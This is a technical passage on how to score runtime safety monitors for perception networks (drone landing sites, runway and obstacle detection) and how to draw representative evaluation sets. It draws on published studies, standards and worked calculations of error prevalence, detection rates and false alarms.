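Here $\bar h$ is the average hazard of the site's pixels, from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ keeps the scores of permitted sites well above those of forbidden ones. The earlier drone study set $\kappa$ to 0.5 and gave grass a hazard of 0, people 1/3 and trees 1. A lawn therefore scores 1, a wood 0.5 and a site covered entirely by people 0.83. People count as a low hazard because the drone is supposed to come down by parachute. Guerin and colleagues say that other applications may need other values.

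| Scored by | SG | RH |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Site where the drone lands | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The gap exists partly because the drone lands only once. If the monitor accepts the best candidate, its decisions about the others make no difference.

The other reason is that a wrong rejection can be dangerous. If the monitor rejects the only safe site, the drone may come down on a road. In the earlier study's unaltered photographs, the site the software chose without a monitor scored 0.502 higher on average than the place where the drone would land by parachute. A monitor that rejected everything would therefore have an SG of −0.502 when scored by landing site. Under the first rule, it would have a perfect SG because it would reject every unsafe candidate.

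The same study tested a stricter monitor that also rejects a site when the network is unsure whether a pixel is safe. On photographs with shifted pixels, this monitor rejected 81% of the unsafe candidates instead of 70%, but also 25% of the safe ones instead of 14%. Its SG, scored by landing site, was 0.053 instead of 0.134.

Scoring by landing site does not account for the time the monitor takes. Another version of the monitor, which runs the network repeatedly to measure its uncertainty, had an SG of 0.148 on the unaltered photographs, against 0.144 for the basic version. But it added about 35 seconds per image instead of 2, and a drone with a failing battery may not have that long. The parachute score is also a guess, because the camera points forward at an angle and does not show the ground directly below. Guerin and colleagues used the bottom centre of the photograph in its place.

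### Denominators

Part of the gap between 0.805 and 0.108 is unrelated to where the drone lands. In the first row of the drone table, SG and RH add up to 1. If they were shares of all candidates, every candidate would have been unsafe, so they are more likely to be shares of the unsafe candidates only. In the earlier study, the monitor's recall averaged over the six image conditions is also 0.805, which supports this reading. The published code could confirm it.

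The published figures are enough to estimate the shares of all candidates. For the unaltered photographs, the monitor's recall $R$ was 0.816, its false positive rate $F$ was 0.105, and its precision $P$, the share of rejected sites that really were unsafe, was 0.813. If $\pi$ is the unsafe share of all candidates, then

$$P=\frac{R\pi}{R\pi+F(1-\pi)}$$

which gives $\pi\approx0.36$. As a share of all candidates, SG would be 0.816 × 0.36, or about 0.29, and RH would be about 0.07. The same calculation for all six conditions gives an average SG of about 0.35. On this estimate, roughly two thirds of the drop from 0.805 to 0.108 comes from the denominator.

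The three runway monitors in series had an SG of 0.097 as a share of all images, and they caught 48% of the network's errors. The share of errors caught is useful for comparing monitors, but it cannot serve as an expected return because it would be the same if the network made a hundred times fewer errors.

### Counting only dangerous errors

An engineer without a simulator can still avoid treating all errors alike. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose counting only errors that could contribute to a crash, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres, and only in the driving situations where they are dangerous.

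*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies a rule of this kind to a detector that looks for a stopped car ahead. A miss counts as dangerous only if the car is inside a marked region in front of the vehicle. The paper's monitor rejected 3.2% of the images. When every missed object counted as an error, its SG was 0.0175 and its AC 0.0145, so more than half of its rejections were justified. When only dangerous misses counted, its SG was zero and its AC 0.032, because it caught none of the roughly eleven dangerous misses. The paper nevertheless concludes that the monitor can protect against them.

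### From frames to crashes

A rate per frame is still a long way from a rate of crashes. Salay and colleagues criticise an earlier template for safety arguments that contained two claims with no calculation to connect them. One was that a vehicle would have at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other was that its detector identified traffic lights in 87% of images. They connect the two levels with a product:

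$$\begin{aligned}\Pr(\text{crash})={}&\Pr(\text{crash}\mid\text{errors, situation})\\&\times\Pr(\text{errors}\mid\text{situation})\times\Pr(\text{situation})\end{aligned}$$

The 2025 paper fills in this product for the stopped car. It puts the rate of misses at 0.232, including a margin for sampling error. It assumes that the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and 10 frames per second, the vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the rate of encounters is 1.11/500, or 0.0022 per frame. The paper also assumes that every miss leads to a crash. The result is

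$$0.232\times0.0022\times1.0=0.00051$$

At 36,000 frames per hour, this comes to about 18 crashes per hour, because the vehicle would meet 80 stopped cars and hit 23% of them. The paper presents this figure as an upper bound for a safety expert to review, but a bound this high cannot support a claim that the vehicle is safe.

The calculation's main problem is that it counts a miss in one frame as a crash. According to the same paper, the vehicle's software keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row, and a crash takes 5 more misses. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be $0.232^{14}$, or about one in a billion. With one such chance per encounter, the vehicle would crash about once in ten million hours. If the detector instead detected each car either in every frame or in none, the rate would still be 18 crashes per hour.

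Whether the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame depends on why it misses cars. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors caused by rain or snow may be independent, while those caused by a car's reflective surface will persist as long as the car is in view. An average over separate images does not show which kind of error occurred.

The 0.232 is also doubtful. The product should use the miss rate among encounters with a stopped car, but the paper's formula divides by all images taken in similar conditions, including those without a stopped car. In the paper's monitor test, only about 0.5% of images contained a dangerous miss. Both figures could be right if 0.232 is the miss rate among images with a stopped car ahead and such images make up about 2% of the set.

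The other two factors are also assumptions. One stopped car every 500 metres may be reasonable for a busy city street, but not for an open motorway. Salay and colleagues accept a crash probability of 1 as a cautious choice when the final bound is still low enough. When it is not, as here, they suggest inserting errors into simulated drives and counting the crashes.

### From a safety target to an error rate

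Pai works in the opposite direction, from a target for the whole system to a limit on the model's errors. The example is a camera system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability $p$, then

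$$\Pr(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the limit when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit.

A network that misses 10% of images could therefore be good enough for this system. But if glare off the sign spoiled all 12 images whenever it spoiled one, the system would miss the sign in 10% of operations, 500 times the limit.

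Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but defends assuming independence when setting the requirements. Pai says that engineers must test the finished component without that assumption, so a low error rate on separate images is not enough, and the test must include whole sequences from real approaches. The calculation covers only missed signs. Pai leaves false alarms to future work, so the method does not yet limit how much mission return the system may lose to needless warnings.

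## Drawing an evaluation set for a domain nobody has fully specified

The average over an evaluation set approaches the expected return if the images come from the input distribution $p(x)$. For most systems, nobody has written down that distribution, and the domain is only partly specified. Engineers usually ask for a "representative" set instead, but the word has several meanings, and a set that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the others.

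### Four meanings of "representative"

Statisticians have argued about the word "representative" since 1895, when Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a survey of part of a population could stand in for a full count. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the dispute that followed.

Kiaer wanted a miniature of the population, with every group present in its true proportion. In one survey, officials used census data to decide how many people to question in each county. The interviewers then chose the households themselves, taking care to visit rich and poor ones as well as typical middle-class ones. Such a sample matches the population on the characteristics that someone thought to match, but it cannot match on all characteristics, because the list is endless and the combinations would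 have to match too.

In 1934 Jerzy Neyman found it hard to say what makes a sample representative, but he could define a representative method, in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, since an analyst who knows them can correct for them with weights. A single random sample may still be unrepresentative by chance, but random sampling offers protection even for characteristics nobody has thought of, which a sample built as a miniature of the population does not.

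A third meaning of "representative" is coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare this to Noah's Ark, because the sample must contain at least one member of each relevant group, in any proportion. They also found that some authors simply assert that their data is representative. For example, the documentation of one set of questions about dates and times calls it representative of all time-related information because it comes from large Wikipedia passages.

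The last meaning is fitness for a stated question. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, trained five networks to recognise skin cancer on a popular collection of images in which light skin outnumbers dark skin by about 20 to 1. They report a ratio of 22 to 1 for the source population, so the collection closely matches its proportions of light and dark skin. But on 167 images from a clinic in Bogotá, all five networks had lower precision and recall for malignant lesions on darker skin. The Bogotá set is small and not a random sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An evaluation set of 167 images in the original proportions, however, would contain only about eight of dark skin, too few to reveal much of a gap.

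Wiesbrock gives a railway version of the problem. Suppose a train may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and dark-skinned people at $2\times10^{-8}$. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about $10^{-8}$, as required, although the system is twice as dangerous as allowed for half the population. A correct average can therefore be used to predict how many people the train will miss, but not to judge whether it is safe enough for each of them.

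### What the sample average needs

A little algebra shows which of these properties matter for estimating SG. Divide the domain into strata, which are groups of inputs that share stated conditions, such as fog or night. Let stratum $k$ make up a share $P_k$ of operation and $w_k$ of the evaluation set. Let $\mu_k$ be the average of the monitor's effect $\hat d$ over the inputs of that stratum in operation, and $m_k$ its expected average over the inputs that the engineer selects from it. The selection bias is then

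$$\sum_k w_k m_k-\sum_k P_k\mu_k=\sum_k (w_k-P_k)\,\mu_k+\sum_k w_k\,(m_k-\mu_k)$$

A miniature has the correct proportions, so it removes the first sum on the right but not the second. If 30% of driving takes place at night and 30% of the images show night, but all the night images come from well-lit streets, the estimate is still wrong even though the proportions match. Drawing at random within each stratum removes the second sum. Drawing at random from all of operation with equal chances removes both sums on average, even if nobody has defined any strata.

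Coverage does not remove either sum, and a random sample does not guarantee coverage. A condition that occurs in one image per thousand will be absent from 37% of random samples of 1,000 independent images. The estimate is unbiased over many such samples, but the engineer has only one, and it may contain no images of that condition.

### The circularity

Drawing a random sample from operation requires access to operation. Without it, the engineer has to judge a finished set by comparing it with the population, which is circular. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a working group from the aviation, rail and car industries, points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. For example, to show that 4% of the images ought to contain fog, someone must already know that 4% of operation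 takes place in fog.

Images make the comparison even harder. Survey researchers can compare the ages and incomes in a sample with those in a census, but pixel values don't explicitly record conditions such as fog. The white paper concludes that engineers can detect some unrepresentative image sets but cannot guarantee in advance that a set is representative. One clear mismatch is enough to reject a set, but even many matches don't prove that it is representative.

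Neyman's idea partly avoids this circularity, because engineers have to justify the sampling procedure rather than the resulting mix of conditions. If they take every ten-thousandth frame from a fleet of cars, fog will appear in the sample about as often as the fleet encounters it, even if nobody knows how common it is. But a system not yet in service has no operation to sample. Engineers can fit the same camera to ordinary cars or aircraft and record footage while people are in control, but they must then assume that the automated system would meet the same scenes.

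Another option is to narrow the domain. The white paper advises restricting the use of a model whose domain is not fully known. ISO 34503, a standard for automated vehicles, distinguishes the operational design domain from the "target operational domain", the real conditions a system may encounter. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, explain that nobody can specify the target domain, so designers choose an operational design domain as close to it as they can and ensure that the system switches off outside the chosen domain. A narrower domain is easier to sample, but the estimate then covers fewer of the conditions the vehicle will meet.

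Engineers can also derive the limits of the domain from records. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition, such as a combination of speed and altitude, as an anchor point. A new condition $x$ has an affinity $\alpha_i(x)$ to each anchor, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them as

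$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

and places $x$ inside the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. With an affinity of 0.4 to each of three anchors, for example, the total is $1-0.6^3=0.784$. Engineers set the threshold with records they have held back, by choosing what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If a condition known to lie outside the domain scores too high, the method shrinks the influence of the nearest anchors.

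This approach avoids drawing boundaries by hand and can fit irregular ones, such as a safe landing speed that depends on the weather. But it estimates which conditions can occur, not how often. Because it merges repeated records of a condition, one met once in ten years of flying affects the boundary as much as one met every day. It also cannot extend the domain to conditions far from any in the records.

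### Recorded operation, quotas and combinations

A simple random sample from operational logs estimates the expected return directly and requires no list of conditions. Taking every $k$-th frame usually also works, unless the interval coincides with a regular pattern, such as a daily timetable. Choosing whole drives at random and labelling every image in them is often cheaper. This cluster sampling also gives an unbiased average if the drives are of equal length, but the average is less precise than one from the same number of images drawn separately.

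The logs must be complete. If a fleet keeps only the seconds around each hard braking, a random draw from its logs represents hard braking rather than the fleet's driving as a whole. Footage that other people chose to publish has a similar problem. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2023) introduces a dataset of runway images that are mostly synthetic, with a smaller number of real ones taken from landing videos on selected YouTube channels. The real images are useful for checking that a detector works on camera images at all, but landings that someone filmed and uploaded are not a random sample of landings.

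Quotas by condition let engineers put enough night and fog into a set. Drawing at random within each condition is stratified sampling, which estimates the expected return in each condition separately. It also estimates the overall return if the quotas match how often each condition occurs in operation, usually with less sampling noise than a simple random draw. If collectors instead fill the quotas with whatever data is convenient, the set has the same weakness as the samples Kiaer's interviewers chose. A thousand images from one foggy weekend would fill the fog quota but may not represent fog elsewhere.

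Combinatorial designs test many combinations of conditions with few cases. For example, four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and three kinds of road give 36 combinations, but 12 well-chosen cases are enough to include every *pair* of values, such as fog with darkness or darkness with a motorway. Such a set is efficient for finding errors caused by two conditions occurring together. However, it is unsuitable for estimating an average, because each kind of weather appears in three of the 12 cases, so fog makes up a quarter of the set even if it accounts for 1% of driving.

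### Simulated, damaged and deliberately difficult cases

In a simulator, engineers can choose any distribution of cases, and the average they obtain applies to that distribution. They could draw from $p(x)$ if they knew it. Simulation spares them from collecting cases in the real world, particularly dangerous ones, but they still have to decide how common each case should be.

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered the same planned aircraft positions with five image sources for *LARD 2.0*, a successor to the original runway dataset. Three sources were collections of satellite imagery and two were flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, one of the simulators, did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four sources. The positions and runways were nearly the same, so the difference comes mostly from the rendering. A score from one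 simulator may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to a real camera.

Adding artificial damage to existing images takes less work than simulating new ones, and the labels remain valid as long as the damage does not move anything in the image. For their second runway experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage at three strengths to 2,212 images, producing 33,180 altered images. The results on each of the 15 versions estimate how the system performs *given* that damage. Averaging all 15 equally would assume that the camera suffers heavy noise on one landing in 15 and never produces an undamaged image. To include the results in an expected return, someone must supply the frequency of each kind and strength of damage.

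Some tests are designed to find failures. An expert may pick scenes that seem difficult, or a program may keep altering a scene until the detector misses the pedestrian. The white paper mentions expert selection of unusual cases and acknowledges that it makes the sample less representative. If a search finds 40 failures in 500 attempts, the 8% measures how well the search finds failures, and a better search would raise it without any change in the system.

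A search can still lead to an estimate if it identifies a *region* where the system fails. Suppose a search suggests that the detector misses pedestrians when the sun is low and the road is wet. Engineers can then draw cases at random from that region. If these conditions make up 0.2% of driving and the detector fails on 30% of the draws, the region contributes $0.002\times0.3=0.0006$ to the overall failure rate. Engineers have to measure both factors separately, but they might not have thought to do so without the search.

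Deliberate selection is also necessary at the edges of a domain. Kaakai and colleagues define an edge case as having exactly one parameter at its limit, such as an aircraft at its maximum permitted speed, and they require the model to behave correctly there. If the parameter varies continuously, a random draw will almost never land exactly on the limit. Kaakai and colleagues also warn of "inliers", which are faulty records that are hard to spot because they look normal, such as a record with a value entered in the wrong units. Inliers inflate the count of ordinary cases.

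### Probabilistically extended ontologies

If engineers cannot sample from operation, they need a model of it. Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistically extended ontology, using the example of a driverless train detecting obstacles. An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations. The extension attaches a probability to each combination.

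The engineer begins by dividing every property into classes. Wind can be calm, weak, moderate or strong, and a stretch of track can be nearly straight or sharply curved. The combinations of classes partition the domain into cells, so every situation belongs to exactly one cell. Even ten properties with four classes each give $4^{10}$ cells, or about a million, which is too many for anyone to find a probability for each.

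Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the distribution of each property, which takes 40 numbers in this example, and a description of how the properties depend on one another. An algorithm computes the rest. Some dependencies are logical, such as the rule that it never snows when it is warm. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If the two were independent, warm snowy weather would make up 3% of the model. Once the engineer adds the rule, all the snow must fall in the cold 40%, so the probability of snow on a cold day becomes $0.05/0.40=12.5\%$. The overall shares of snow and warmth stay the same.

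Other dependencies are looser. Temperature roughly follows a curve $F(t)$ over the day, low at dawn and higher around noon. Among all joint distributions $\pi$ that agree with the known distributions of temperature $T$ and time $t$, the algorithm chooses the one that stays closest to the curve:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{T,\,t}\,|T-F(t)|\;\pi(T,t)$$

This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software can solve. The engineer can then add noise so that a cold noon can still occur occasionally.

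Wiesbrock proposes dividing the classes until the system is likely to fail equally often everywhere within each class, so that it no longer matters which case from the class the tester picks. To create a test, the tester draws a cell according to its probability, picks exact values within its ranges, and renders the scene.

Suppose a detector fails on 2% of night images from lit streets and 20% of those from unlit streets, and 80% of night driving is on lit streets. The failure rate at night is $0.8\times2\%+0.2\times20\%=5.6\%$. A tester who treats night as one class and samples lit and unlit streets equally often will measure 11%. Splitting the class into lit and unlit streets corrects the estimate, provided the tester knows that street lighting matters and how common it is.

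That proviso is hard to meet. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly carry out the refinement systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as possible. The rule also depends on the system's failure rates, which the test is supposed to measure, so classes that are fine enough for one detector may be too coarse for its successor.

### Where the probabilities come from

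In the railway example, the frequency of rain and fog comes from weather services, and the mix of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines from railway institutes. Wind speeds in Germany follow a known family of curves, so a few parameters can describe them. Where no figures are available, Wiesbrock often assumes that all values are equally likely, as for the number of sections in a stretch of track, the spacing of signals and the behaviour of cars on crossing roads. The model also leaves out that drivers usually slow down as they approach a crossing, which seems important for a system that has to detect cars on the line.

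Official statistics may measure the wrong quantity. The share of the year in which Germany has fog is not the share of train journeys in fog, because fog is more common in the morning and evening and trains run to a timetable. Shares also depend on whether they are measured by distance or by time. A train that travels 200 km at 200 km/h and then 50 km at 50 km/h covers 80% of the distance on the fast line but spends only half its time there. A camera that takes pictures at a steady rate would record half its images on each line, so a model built from track lengths would give the wrong mix of images.

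The dependencies between conditions are probably the weakest part. An engineer can look up how common fog and darkness are, but may find no record of how often they coincide. If fog is present 10% of the time and darkness 40%, they could coincide anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. Assuming independence gives 4%. If a detector fails on half of all dark, foggy images, these conditions add 0.02 to the failure rate under independence, but 0.05 if fog occurs only in the dark.

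Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the true distribution is better than none, and reports experiments in which even rough models gave much better results than combinatorial sets. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since a model that gives a dangerous condition a probability near zero could do worse than equal quotas. But a model makes its assumptions visible, which a folder of images does not. A railway operator can look at the model and object that a probability of 40% is too high for freight lines.

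The evidence so far comes from a simple image-classification example and an exploratory railway project. Wiesbrock says the next step is a detailed trial on a real AI system, including a comparison with conventional methods.

### The runway images

The LARD dataset has an unusually explicit domain, which makes it possible to see how an image set can differ from its domain. Before training their network, Dario and colleagues removed the 36% of training images that lay outside their stated ranges, which left 7,868. They kept such images in the test set, about a fifth of which lies outside the ranges.

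Those test images fall outside the domain, so they do not belong in an average over it. They can be used to test whether a domain monitor rejects such inputs, but the monitor's SG and AC then depend on how many of them the test set contains. Nothing suggests that one in five real approaches would break the limits.

The limits themselves have also moved. Dario and colleagues took theirs from Cappi and colleagues, and LARD 2.0 uses different ones:

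| Parameter | Cappi and colleagues, 2024 | Bougacha and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | −3° to 3° |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | −5.2° to −1.8° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° far out, −10° to 10° near the runway |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | −24° to 24° far out, −18.5° to 18.5° near the runway |

An aircraft banking at 12° three kilometres from the runway was outside the domain in 2024 and may be inside it in 2026. The figure of 7,868 therefore depends on the chosen definition as much as on the images.

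Bougacha and colleagues found more serious gaps in the original dataset. Some of its simulated approaches were unrealistic, and it included only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Cappi and colleagues had limited the domain to positions that suit only one runway, partly because a detector cannot easily determine which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use. The images therefore matched the domain, but both left out much of commercial aviation.

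LARD 2.0 starts from the 300 busiest airports and keeps the 260 with usable satellite imagery. For each runway and image source, it draws ten positions uniformly from the permitted ranges in each of three segments of the approach. This gives good coverage and is easy to reproduce, but real approaches are not uniformly distributed. Suppose pilots' lateral angles follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5°. About 95% of real positions would then lie within 1° of the centreline, compared with only a third of the images. A quiet runway also contributes as many images as a busy one.

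The generator can instead draw positions from a bell curve or accept recorded flight paths, such as those that aircraft broadcast by radio. An engineer could therefore sample positions from real operation and simulate only the pictures, without guessing how positions are distributed. The pictures would still lack varied weather, because LARD 2.0 keeps to ideal conditions so that all five sources remain comparable.

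Quality control can also change the mix of images. The plan called for 30 images of each of about 980 runways from each of five sources, or roughly 147,000. About 110,000 remain, a quarter fewer than planned. Reasons for rejection include missing runway markings and camera positions inside a hillside. If mountain airports lost more images than others, the set now under-represents them.

An image that shows several runways can be inside the domain for one runway and outside it for another. LARD 2.0 therefore labels each runway separately and adds an "extended" category for those slightly beyond the limits. Whether extended runways count as correct answers can change which detector scores higher. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the domain and another on both categories. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, the first scored 0.697 and the second 0.627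 when only runways inside the domain counted. When extended runways counted too, the first scored 0.650 and the second 0.694.

### Keeping the evaluation set separate

Dario and colleagues divided the 7,868 remaining images by runway, with 22 runways (6,410 images) for training and five (1,458 images) for validation, which developers use to check a model while they are still adjusting it. None of these runways appears in the test set. Each runway has about 290 images on average, so if they had divided the images at random in the same ratio, the training set would have contained about 240 images of the same runway as a typical validation image. The network could then have scored well by memorizing the surroundings.

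LARD 2.0 goes further and splits its data by airport, half for training and half for testing, since two runways at one airport may share the same terminal, coastline and hills. The equivalent for a car would be to split by street or town instead of by frame.

Dividing the data by location assumes that the system will have to work in new places. This is right for an aircraft that may land anywhere. For a shuttle bus that only ever follows one fixed route, new recordings of that route, made on other days, would represent its operation better than recordings of unfamiliar streets.

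Any choice made by looking at the results, including the choice of a threshold, also uses up data. The runway detector reports a runway only if its confidence exceeds 0.695. Dario and colleagues chose this value to balance missed runways against false detections, but they do not say which images they used to choose it. Validation images would be fine, but if they used the test images, the published error rate of 20.2% is probably a little too low.

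The working group behind the white paper disagreed about whether the training data must be representative too. Some members wanted to require this only of the test set. Others objected that developers would then discover weaknesses in the training data late and expensively, and that one layer of checking would disappear. For the estimate, only the test set has to come from $p(x)$, so a developer may fill the training set with foggy examples if this produces a better detector.

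### Data requirements in standards and law

The standard definitions of an operational design domain cover which conditions can occur, but not how often. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines the domain by operating conditions such as environment, geography and time of day. ISO 21448, which covers the safety of road vehicles' intended functions, adopts the concept. Guidance from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, uses nearly the same wording but applies it to the machine-learning component instead of the whole system.

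According to Cappi and colleagues, the planned aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 requires developers to turn the domain into data quality requirements, which can give each parameter a range and, where applicable, a distribution. For example, weather can be expressed as a range of brightness and contrast in the image, and the distribution may differ between airports with different weather, such as Toulouse and Montreal. The requirements they consider include completeness and representativeness as separate items, along with accuracy and the suitability of the source. The standard was still unpublished when they wrote in 2024.

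Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. Representativeness in this sense is closest to fitness for a stated question, and the article sets no numerical test of what is sufficient. As adopted, the Act does not apply Article 10 directly to AI in cars and aircraft covered by the EU's separate safety laws for those products. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirement into account when it makes detailed rules under those laws.

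## How the mix of cases in the set changes the estimates

An evaluation set can give the wrong average because its images are in the wrong proportions, even if every image is genuine, correctly labelled and from inside the domain. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs, getting 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs right. The supplier promises a German customer 90% accuracy, and the customer asks two experienced testers to check this with 1,000 images each.

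| Set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would confirm the promise and the second would reject it, although neither made a mistake in labelling or arithmetic. They would still disagree by eight percentage points if each tested 100,000 images and kept their own proportions of dogs and cats. Wiesbrock points out that either could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for dogs and cats correctly.

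The 90.7% assumes three dogs for every four cats, roughly the ratio of the animals in Germany. But accuracy depends on how many *photographs* show each animal. A street camera photographs dogs on their walks and misses the cats that stay indoors. If it photographs four dogs for every cat, the accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 95% = 87%, which is less than the supplier promised.

### Error prevalence

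In terms of errors, the first tester's set has an error prevalence of 6% and the second's has 14%. All three measures of a monitor depend on this number. Let $\pi$ be the error prevalence, $R$ the monitor's detection rate, or recall, and $F$ its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate. Under the simple scoring rule, SG counts the errors that the monitor rejects, which are a share $R$ of a share $\pi$ of all inputs. The same reasoning gives the other two:

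$$SG=\pi R\qquad RH=\pi(1-R)\qquad AC=(1-\pi)F$$

The monitor in the thousand-image example has a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Suppose those rates also hold on the road, but the model is wrong on only 0.5% of images there instead of 5%.

| Error prevalence | SG | RH | AC | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0995 | 33 |

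SG falls to a tenth while AC hardly moves, because almost all outputs were correct to begin with.

A change in prevalence can reverse the decision to install the monitor. Suppose the designers consider catching one error worth raising ten false alarms, so they score the monitor as SG − 0.1 × AC. The score is 0.0205 at the evaluation set's prevalence of 5%, but −0.007 at the road's prevalence of 0.5%, where the monitor is not worth having.

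Engineers sometimes fill a set with difficult cases to be cautious. This usually works for RH, because the set makes the system look more dangerous than it is, but it makes the estimate of SG too optimistic by exaggerating what the monitor contributes.

Precision, the share of rejections that are justified, depends even more visibly on the mix of cases. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested monitors that should reject unfamiliar kinds of images. When the unfamiliar images were Belgian traffic signs, a monitor trained on German signs rejected 51% of the Belgian signs and 50% of the German ones, with a precision of 0.17. When the unfamiliar images were ordinary photographs, it rejected 63% of the photographs and 56% of the German signs, with a precision of 0.81.

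The monitor had barely improved. The published rates imply that unfamiliar images made up about 17% of the first set and 79% of the second, so a monitor that rejected images at random would have nearly matched its precision on both sets. If the second set had also contained 17% unfamiliar images, the monitor's precision on it would have been about 0.18. The paper acknowledges that the amounts of familiar and unfamiliar data can influence its results.

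### When the rates change too

One shortcut is to measure $R$ and $F$ on any convenient set and then insert the error prevalence from operation into the formulas. This works if the types of error occur in the same proportions in the set as in operation, and so do the types of correct output.

Doctors face the same question with diagnostic tests, where the detection rate is called "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate is called "specificity". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both as inherently stable, but notes that they can vary with how common the disease is. In one scenario in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, sensitivity falls and specificity rises as the disease becomes rarer, and each varies by 30%. A test that specialists developed on patients they already suspected of having a disease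 tends to miss a larger share of cases when general practitioners use it to screen everyone, because more of the cases in the wider population are mild.

Some perception errors are also easier to detect than others. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the errors caused by fog but only 30% of errors in clear weather, such as missing a distant pedestrian. If half the errors in the evaluation set come from fog, the detection rate is 0.6. If fog causes only a tenth of the errors on the road, the detection rate there is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. With an error prevalence of 0.5%, SG is then 0.0018, whereas the shortcut gives 0.003.

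In general, if stratum $k$ makes up a share $P_k$ of operation and has its own prevalence $\pi_k$ and rates $R_k$ and $F_k$, the overall rates are

$$R=\frac{\sum_k P_k\,\pi_k\,R_k}{\sum_k P_k\,\pi_k}\qquad F=\frac{\sum_k P_k\,(1-\pi_k)\,F_k}{\sum_k P_k\,(1-\pi_k)}$$

The overall prevalence and the overall rates both depend on the shares $P_k$, so a change of mix generally changes both. Adjusting the prevalence while keeping the rates fixed is safe only when the rates are about the same in every stratum, or when prevalence changes by the same factor in every stratum and errors remain rare.

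### Two monitors for a runway detector

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how much real monitors' rates can vary. They tested two of their monitors on the 2,212 ordinary ("nominal") images and on the 15 corrupted versions of those images.

The input-distribution monitor uses only the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. For each runway the network reports, the model-behaviour monitor checks whether the values in a late layer of the network fall within the ranges that correct detections produced during training.

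| Images | Monitor | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Input-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Nominal | Model-behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Strongest brightness change | Input-distribution | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 |
| Strongest brightness change | Model-behaviour | 0.204 | 0.401 | 0.098 |

On nominal images the two monitors catch almost the same number of errors, but the input-distribution monitor raises more than twice as many false alarms. On the brightest images it leaves no hazard, but only because it rejects every image, which follows from its SG and AC adding up to 1.

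Dividing the published figures by the shares of wrong and correct outputs gives the rates, which the paper does not list:

| Images | Model wrong | Input-distribution: errors caught / false alarms | Model-behaviour: errors caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Slight brightness change | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Strongest brightness change | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
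| Strongest fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Strongest noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The input-distribution monitor can distinguish strange images from normal ones, but among images of the same kind it rejects wrong and correct outputs at nearly the same rate, as every row shows. Yet in a set that is half nominal and half very bright, it would catch 80% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 46%. Much of this apparent ability to detect errors comes from mixing nominal images, which it mostly accepts, with very bright ones, which it always rejects.

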